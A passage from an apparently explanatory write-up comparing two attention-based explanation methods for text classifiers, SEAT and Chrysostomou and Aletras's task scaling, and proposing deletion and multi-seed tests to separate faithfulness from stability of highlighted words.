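The comparison also involves separately trained classifiers, and the scaled ones' predictions may simply be easier to flip. The results for leave-one-out, gradient times input and integrated gradients suggest this, because these methods also usually needed fewer deletions in the scaled classifiers, although none of them reads the attention weights directly. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that their product ranking beat these methods in 40 of 50 combinations, but in that comparison they applied the rival methods to the unscaled classifiers. Deleting words in random order from each classifier's input would help to distinguish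 a better ranking from predictions that are easier to flip.

### Two different aims

SEAT assumes that the top words of ordinary attention are correct and is designed to keep them in place. Task scaling is based on the view that attention is a poor guide to individual words, and it makes the output depend more directly on those words. It has no mechanism for keeping the highlights the same across seeds, and its word factors start from random values, which adds another source of variation.

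Chrysostomou and Aletras trained each classifier three times and averaged the F1 scores, but they claim robustness across texts, not across training runs. With the gradient-based rankings, the share of words needed to flip a prediction varied less from text to text. Two classifiers could both show this lower variation and still highlight different words in the same review.

Task scaling therefore needs a test of stability, which would involve retraining with several seeds and comparing the top words by weight times gradient. The code is public, so other researchers could do this. SEAT needs a test of faithfulness, which would involve ranking the words of each text by both the ordinary and the replacement weights, then deleting them in each order from the same classifier's input. If both orders change the predicted label after the same number of deletions, the replacement weights have made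 the highlight steadier but not more faithful.
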